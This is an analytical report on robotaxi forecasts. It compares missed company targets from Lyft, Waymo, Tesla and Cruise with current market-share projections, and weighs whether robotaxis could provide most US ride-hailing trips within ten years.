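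Lyft's forecast failed because the technology wasn't ready. Zimmer's *The Third Transportation Revolution* argued that a professionally run fleet would be cleaner and more dependable than cars rented out by their owners, and that Lyft already knew how to manage busy hours. Companies still make both arguments. But the essay relied on a partnership with General Motors at a time when nobody ran a driverless taxi service. CNN's *Lyft's 10-year plan* (2016) reported that Zimmer also expected every Lyft ride to be driverless within ten years, which made the deadline September 2026. The target of a billion rides comes from Lyft slides presented by Castor.

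Waymo's 2018 figures were upper limits. Waymo's *Meet our newest self-driving vehicle* (2018) promised up to 20,000 Jaguars "in the next few years", and Jaguar Land Rover (2018) expected to build them in the first two years of production, with the first joining the fleet in 2020. A million trips a day from 20,000 cars would be 50 per car. Waymo's cars now give about 20 rides a day, and FutureSearch puts the theoretical ceiling at around 40. In March 2026, Waymo had roughly a fifth as many cars as planned, and each gave less than half as many rides, so total rides were one-fourteenth of the 2018 figure.

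The Chrysler order had no completion date, and Chrysler's parent company had delivered 600 minivans when *Waymo Has Ordered Way Mo' Self-Driving Chrysler Minivans* (Korosec, 2018) reported the order. Slow progress on the technology first delayed Waymo, which then had to wait until August 2023 for permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco.

Tesla's forecast depended least on building new cars, because Elon Musk planned to turn Teslas that customers already owned into robotaxis through a software update. In April 2019, according to Dennin's *Tesla Autonomy Day*, Musk expected the software to drive without anyone watching the road by mid-2020 and regulators in some places to approve it by the end of that year. The software was the obstacle. Approval wouldn't have been a problem everywhere, since Waymo had held a permit to charge for rides in Arizona since 2018.

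Dennin also lists Musk's earlier forecasts. In 2013 Musk thought cars could do 90% of driving within three years. He said full self-driving was three years away in June 2015, two years away in December 2015, and one year away in November 2018. Tesla first carried robotaxi passengers without an employee aboard in January 2026.

In October 2021, two years after missing its first launch date in San Francisco, Cruise showed investors its forecast of a million cars. It also planned to cut the cost of a ride from about $5 a mile to $1.50 by removing the driver, according to NBC DFW. Futu reports that Cruise expected revenue of $50 billion within six years and a profit margin of about 40%. General Motors' finance chief, Paul Jacobson, later stood by the target of $1 billion in 2025, according to EV inFocus.

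Cruise would probably have missed that target even if it had been much more successful. At $20 a ride, $1 billion would take 50 million rides, and Waymo gave 15 million in 2025. Cruise lost its permits after the October 2023 crash and later lost its funding. Jacobson said running robotaxis would take "a significant amount of incremental time and capital", S&P Global reports. General Motors expected to save $1 billion a year by ending the funding, according to Fortune (2024).

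Lack of riders doesn't explain any of these misses. Waymo had a waiting list of more than 150,000 people in Los Angeles in 2024.

### Current forecasts as shares of US trips

Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, expects robots to do most of Uber's trips in 15 to 20 years (2041 to 2046), and "probably not 10 years from now", according to *Uber CEO predicts most rides could be robot operated within 20 years* (Angelo, 2026). These dates may not fit US rides exactly, because the forecast covers robots "of some kind" and Uber's business as a whole. The reasons given for the delay were regulation, building the cars and their sensors, and improving the software. Khosrowshahi expects this slow deployment even though he thinks AI will be able to do the work of 70% to 80% of people within ten years.

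In September 2025, Uber CEO Dara Khosrowshahi expected the company to have more human drivers and couriers for another five to seven years, and job losses to become "a real issue" in 10 to 15 years, according to Slashdot's *Uber CEO Says Robotaxis Could Displace Drivers in 10 To 15 Years* (2025).

The investment bank Goldman Sachs has raised its robotaxi forecasts. In 2025 it forecast 35,000 US robotaxis in 2030, with revenue of $7 billion and about 8% of the ride-hailing market. By April 2026 its revenue forecast was $19 billion for 2030 and $48 billion for 2035 (Goldman Sachs, *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035*, 2026). The full report, *Global AVs* (Chang, Sheridan and colleagues, 2026), forecasts 62,750 cars in 2030 and more than 200,000 in 2035.

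Converting those dollars into market share requires a forecast of the whole market. TD Cowen's *Autonomous Vehicles: The Future is Now* (2025), a summary of the investment bank's research, forecasts that Americans will spend $59 billion on ride-hailing in 2025 and $121 billion in 2034. At that growth rate, about 8% a year, they would spend $88 billion in 2030 and $131 billion in 2035. Goldman's new revenue figures would then be 22% of the market in 2030 and 37% in 2035.

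Estimates based on the number of cars give lower shares. At 20 rides a day each, 62,750 cars would provide 8.8 million rides a week in 2030, or 12% of a market that had grown 5% a year from 60 million rides a week. In 2035, 200,000 cars would provide 28 million, or 30%. The results differ because Goldman expects each car to take in about $300,000 in 2030. At $20 a ride, that is 41 rides a day, about twice what Waymo's cars provide. Longer or more expensive trips could explain part of the gap, but the estimates based on the number of cars look more reliable.

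Goldman expects human drivers to lose much less than robotaxis gain. In Chang and colleagues' central forecast, robotaxis take 5% of human-driven ride-hailing spending in the US and Canada by 2030. In the pessimistic case for drivers, robotaxis win most of the business in the 20 largest cities and every robotaxi ride replaces a human-driven one, so they take 16%. The central forecast implies that under half of robotaxi rides replace human-driven ones. If the share is around half, as the limited evidence from riders suggests, drivers would lose 6% to 11% of that spending.

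S&P Global, a market-data company, forecasts that robotaxis will overtake human drivers in about 2041, according to Gridwise, the driver-app company often credited with the forecast. S&P Global also expects robotaxis to provide about 10% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, according to Quartz. Its forecast is paired with a robotaxi price near $1 a mile, compared with $3.25 for a human driver. Waymo's estimated cost of $11 for a 4.25-mile ride is $2.59 per mile with a passenger. Even a $60,000 car giving 30 rides a day would cost $1.62 a mile, so the forecast depends on costs falling further or trips getting longer.

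S&P Global (2025) also forecasts that US sales of autonomous cars and other light vehicles will reach only about 85,000 in 2035. If sales grew by a third each year until then and each vehicle lasted five years, about 260,000 would be in use that year. If all of them were robotaxis, which is unlikely, they could provide nearly 40% of ride-hailing trips.

| Forecaster | Share of US rides in 2030 | Share in 2035 | Robotaxis reach half | Commercial interest |
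|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khosrowshahi | Not given | Under 50% | 2041 to 2046 | Runs Uber, which relies on human drivers and is investing in robotaxis |
| Goldman Sachs, 2025 | 8% | Not given | Not given | Seeks business from companies it covers |
| Goldman Sachs, 2026 | 12% to 22% | 30% to 37% | Not given | Same |
| S&P Global | 10% | Under 40% | About 2041 | Sells forecasts to the car industry |
| Morgan Stanley, Waymo only | 3% | Not given | Not given | Investment bank |
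| FutureSearch, Waymo only | 4% (in 2031) | Not given | Not given | Sells forecasting software; the author used to work at Waymo |
| TD Cowen, Waymo only | Not given | 5% (in 2034) | Not given | Investment bank |

The market shares in the last three rows are calculated from revenue, on the assumption that Waymo's average fare matches everyone else's. Morgan Stanley's figure is $2.5 billion a year, and TD Cowen's is $6.1 billion. FutureSearch expects Alphabet's Other Bets division to take in $1 billion a quarter from around April 2031, about $900 million of it from Waymo. Goldman forecasts more than $8 billion in Waymo fares by 2030, or 9% of the market.

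Uber has reasons to forecast both early and late replacement of drivers. It plans to invest more than $10 billion in robotaxis and to carry the largest share of driverless trips worldwide by 2029, according to Smart Cities Dive. A date 15 to 20 years away gives investors the prospect of a driverless business without alarming drivers and city councils. Gridwise needs drivers to use its app, and its chief executive, Ryan Green, expects human drivers to dominate ride-hailing "for decades to come".

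TD Cowen thinks that at current costs the best mix has robotaxis providing only 10% to 20% of trips, which would rule out replacing drivers. The bank assumes that robotaxis should be busy even when demand is lowest. In the hypothetical city from the earlier fleet-size calculation, that rule would mean buying only 100 cars, which would do 23% of the driving. But if each car costs $100 a day to own, the cheapest choice would be 600 cars, which would do 89%.

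Some forecasters also expect people to give up their own cars. *The end of the driver's license* (Fore, 2026) reports that Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, thinks nobody will need a driver's licence in 15 to 20 years. Zimmer had expected private car ownership to all but end in major US cities by 2025. Goldman doubts this will happen in the next decade, because owning a car costs between 77 cents and $1 a mile and ride-hailing costs more than $2.

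### The forecast for Waymo's rides at the end of 2026

FutureSearch has made six forecasts of the weekly ride count that Alphabet will report for the fourth quarter of 2026. Each has a median, which FutureSearch thinks Waymo is equally likely to beat or miss, and a range, which it thinks has an 80% chance of containing the result.

| Date of forecast | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| May 27 | 775,000 | 500,000 to 1,150,000 |
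| August 6 | 765,000 | 590,000 to 1,030,000 |
| August 20 | 713,000 | 537,000 to 1,000,000 |
| October 16 | 750,000 | 550,000 to 980,000 |
| November 14 | 770,000 | 520,000 to 1,060,000 |
| November 26 | 650,000 | 510,000 to 880,000 |

The median forecast fell 16% in six months while the bottom of the range barely moved, so the news mostly ruled out very fast growth. Although California had just let Waymo expand, FutureSearch cut its forecast in August because new state data showed that rides had fallen in the spring. California barred Waymo from freeways on November 11, but the order became public only on November 17, three days after FutureSearch's November 14 forecast. The next forecast was 120,000 lower.

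Waymo's target is 1 million rides a week. FutureSearch gives it a one-in-14 chance of getting there, but the same page describes an optimistic scenario, with a 15% to 20% chance, in which it does. Neither probability fits well with the latest range, which puts only a 10% chance on more than 880,000. Even 650,000 may be too high, since Waymo was probably giving 500,000 to 600,000 rides a week in September and has since lost its freeway trips.

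Prediction markets offer a weaker test. In December 2025, traders on Manifold's play-money market *How many paid Waymo rides per week at the end of 2025?* put a 91% chance on 400,000 to 800,000. The leaked figure of 450,000 fell in that range, but traders had already seen it, and the top of the range was twice the bottom. Earlier in the year, when Waymo was providing 250,000 rides a week, one trader suggested that growth might be levelling off. Weekly rides then rose by 80% in eight months.

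### Which way the errors run

Every company target in the first table was far too high. Independent forecasters were also too optimistic, but by less. Goldman Sachs says that more advanced automated driving arrived more slowly than it forecast in 2022. Even S&P Global Mobility's *Autonomous Vehicle Reality Check* (2023), which put widespread adoption at least a decade away, described volumes of hundreds of thousands a year as quite likely before 2030. There were about 12,000 to 13,000 robotaxis worldwide in autumn 2026.

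Since robotaxis became a working business, some forecasts have been too optimistic and others too cautious. BloombergNEF's forecast of 18,500 robotaxis worldwide in 2026 was too high. FutureSearch expected the first paid ride in Waymo's Ojai van around October 1, but it came on July 29. FutureSearch also cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that Tesla would have about 1,000 robotaxis by the end of 2026. Tesla had about 1,300 in use by early December.

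The misses have also become smaller. Waymo's 2018 target was 14 times the volume it eventually reached, four years after the deadline. If it ends 2026 with 500,000 to 650,000 rides a week, its target of a million will have been about 1.5 to 2 times the actual figure. That would still be a large miss for a forecast made less than a year ahead, and company targets should be discounted heavily.

The failure of earlier forecasts is weak evidence against drivers being replaced within ten years. The worst forecasts were wrong about how soon driverless cars would work, but these cars now carry paying passengers in more than a dozen American cities. Lists of old forecasts also tend to include too many spectacular failures, because few people remember a cautious forecast that turned out too low.

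Waymo's past vehicle orders are more relevant today because supply still limits growth. It ordered up to 20,000 Jaguars and took about 4,000, or a fifth. If it takes the same share of the 50,000 Hyundais it has ordered, it will get about 10,000.

### The case for replacement within ten years

If replacement means that robotaxis provide more than half of US ride-hailing trips by late 2036, and the market grows 5% a year from 60 million rides a week, robotaxis would need to provide about 49 million rides a week. Waymo alone provides around 550,000, so rides would have to double about every 18 months. Its fleet grew at that rate in the first half of 2026, even though a pause in freeway rides and a stalled permit made it a poor period. By this estimate, robotaxis could reach half of trips even if growth stayed that slow.

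Other companies could also supply robotaxi rides. At 20 rides a day per car, 49 million rides a week would take 350,000 cars, less than three years' output at the capacity of Tesla's Texas plant. At $125,000 each, they would cost about $44 billion. Chang and colleagues put yearly data-centre investment by the largest technology companies at close to $700 billion, so the money is available if investors expect a return.

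Robotaxis can gain a large share of a local market quickly. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate by YipitData, a receipt-tracking firm, that Waymo had 30% of San Francisco's ride-hailing market 20 months after fully opening there. YipitData's later figure, probably for a larger area, is 15%. The driver workforce could also shrink before robotaxis reach half of trips, because platforms can recruit fewer drivers to replace those who leave.

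### The case against it

Waymo's growth has looked more linear than exponential. It has never added more than about 23,000 weekly rides a month over any long period. Reaching 49 million weekly rides in ten years would take an average of about 400,000 a month, 18 times as many. Every part of the business would have to grow that much, including factories, depots, chargers and the staff who prepare new cities.

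Most of the market also lies outside Waymo's service zones. In April 2026 these covered less than 5% of the area of the 25 largest metropolitan regions but reached about 17% of potential US riders, according to Chang and colleagues. New York, with nearly 8% of the country's rides, has no legal route to driverless service. Uber is campaigning over jobs, congestion and safety because it doesn't expect to get robotaxis into New York, Chicago or Boston otherwise, according to Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* (2026).

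Robotaxis would also have to become much cheaper. At $11 a ride, they undercut human drivers only where drivers want more than about $12.50 an hour, and fares also have to cover engineering. Drivers can respond by accepting less, at least for a while, and platforms can cut their fees, as they did in San Francisco.

A single fault can stop a whole fleet, and a law against Chinese vehicles could cut off Waymo's main source of new cars. Truslow and Higgins, in their paper for the Eno Center for Transportation, expect robotaxis, human drivers and private cars to coexist because each has different costs and suits different trips.

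### Where the two cases disagree

| Question | For replacement | Against | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will operators add more cars each year than the last? | Yes, as Tesla and Waymo compete | No, additions stay fairly steady | Waymo's additions slowed in 2026, while Tesla's rose from almost nothing |
| How far will costs fall? | To about $7 a ride or less | Not far below $11 | Tesla sells the Cybercab for $29,990, but few carry riders |
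| Will the remaining states and cities allow them? | Yes, as the safety record grows | Some won't, and bans will recur | California opened 18 counties, then closed its freeways |
| Who serves the busiest hours? | Larger fleets and private cars | Human drivers | Human drivers still give most Uber rides in Austin |

The yearly growth rate matters most because its effect compounds over ten years. If robotaxi rides grow 40% a year from 550,000 a week, they will reach about 16 million a week by late 2036, or 16% of the market. At 57% a year, they will reach half the market by then, and at 80% they will reach half in early 2034.

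Busy hours matter less than Uber implies, because cheap robotaxis could provide most rides even if human drivers kept all the weekend peak trips.

Waymo's rides in California grew 50% over the year to September 2026. That is slightly below the rate needed to reach half the market by 2036, though Waymo paused freeway rides from May to late July. Its national growth rate was probably higher because it opened in new cities in other states, and Tesla's rides add to overall robotaxi growth.
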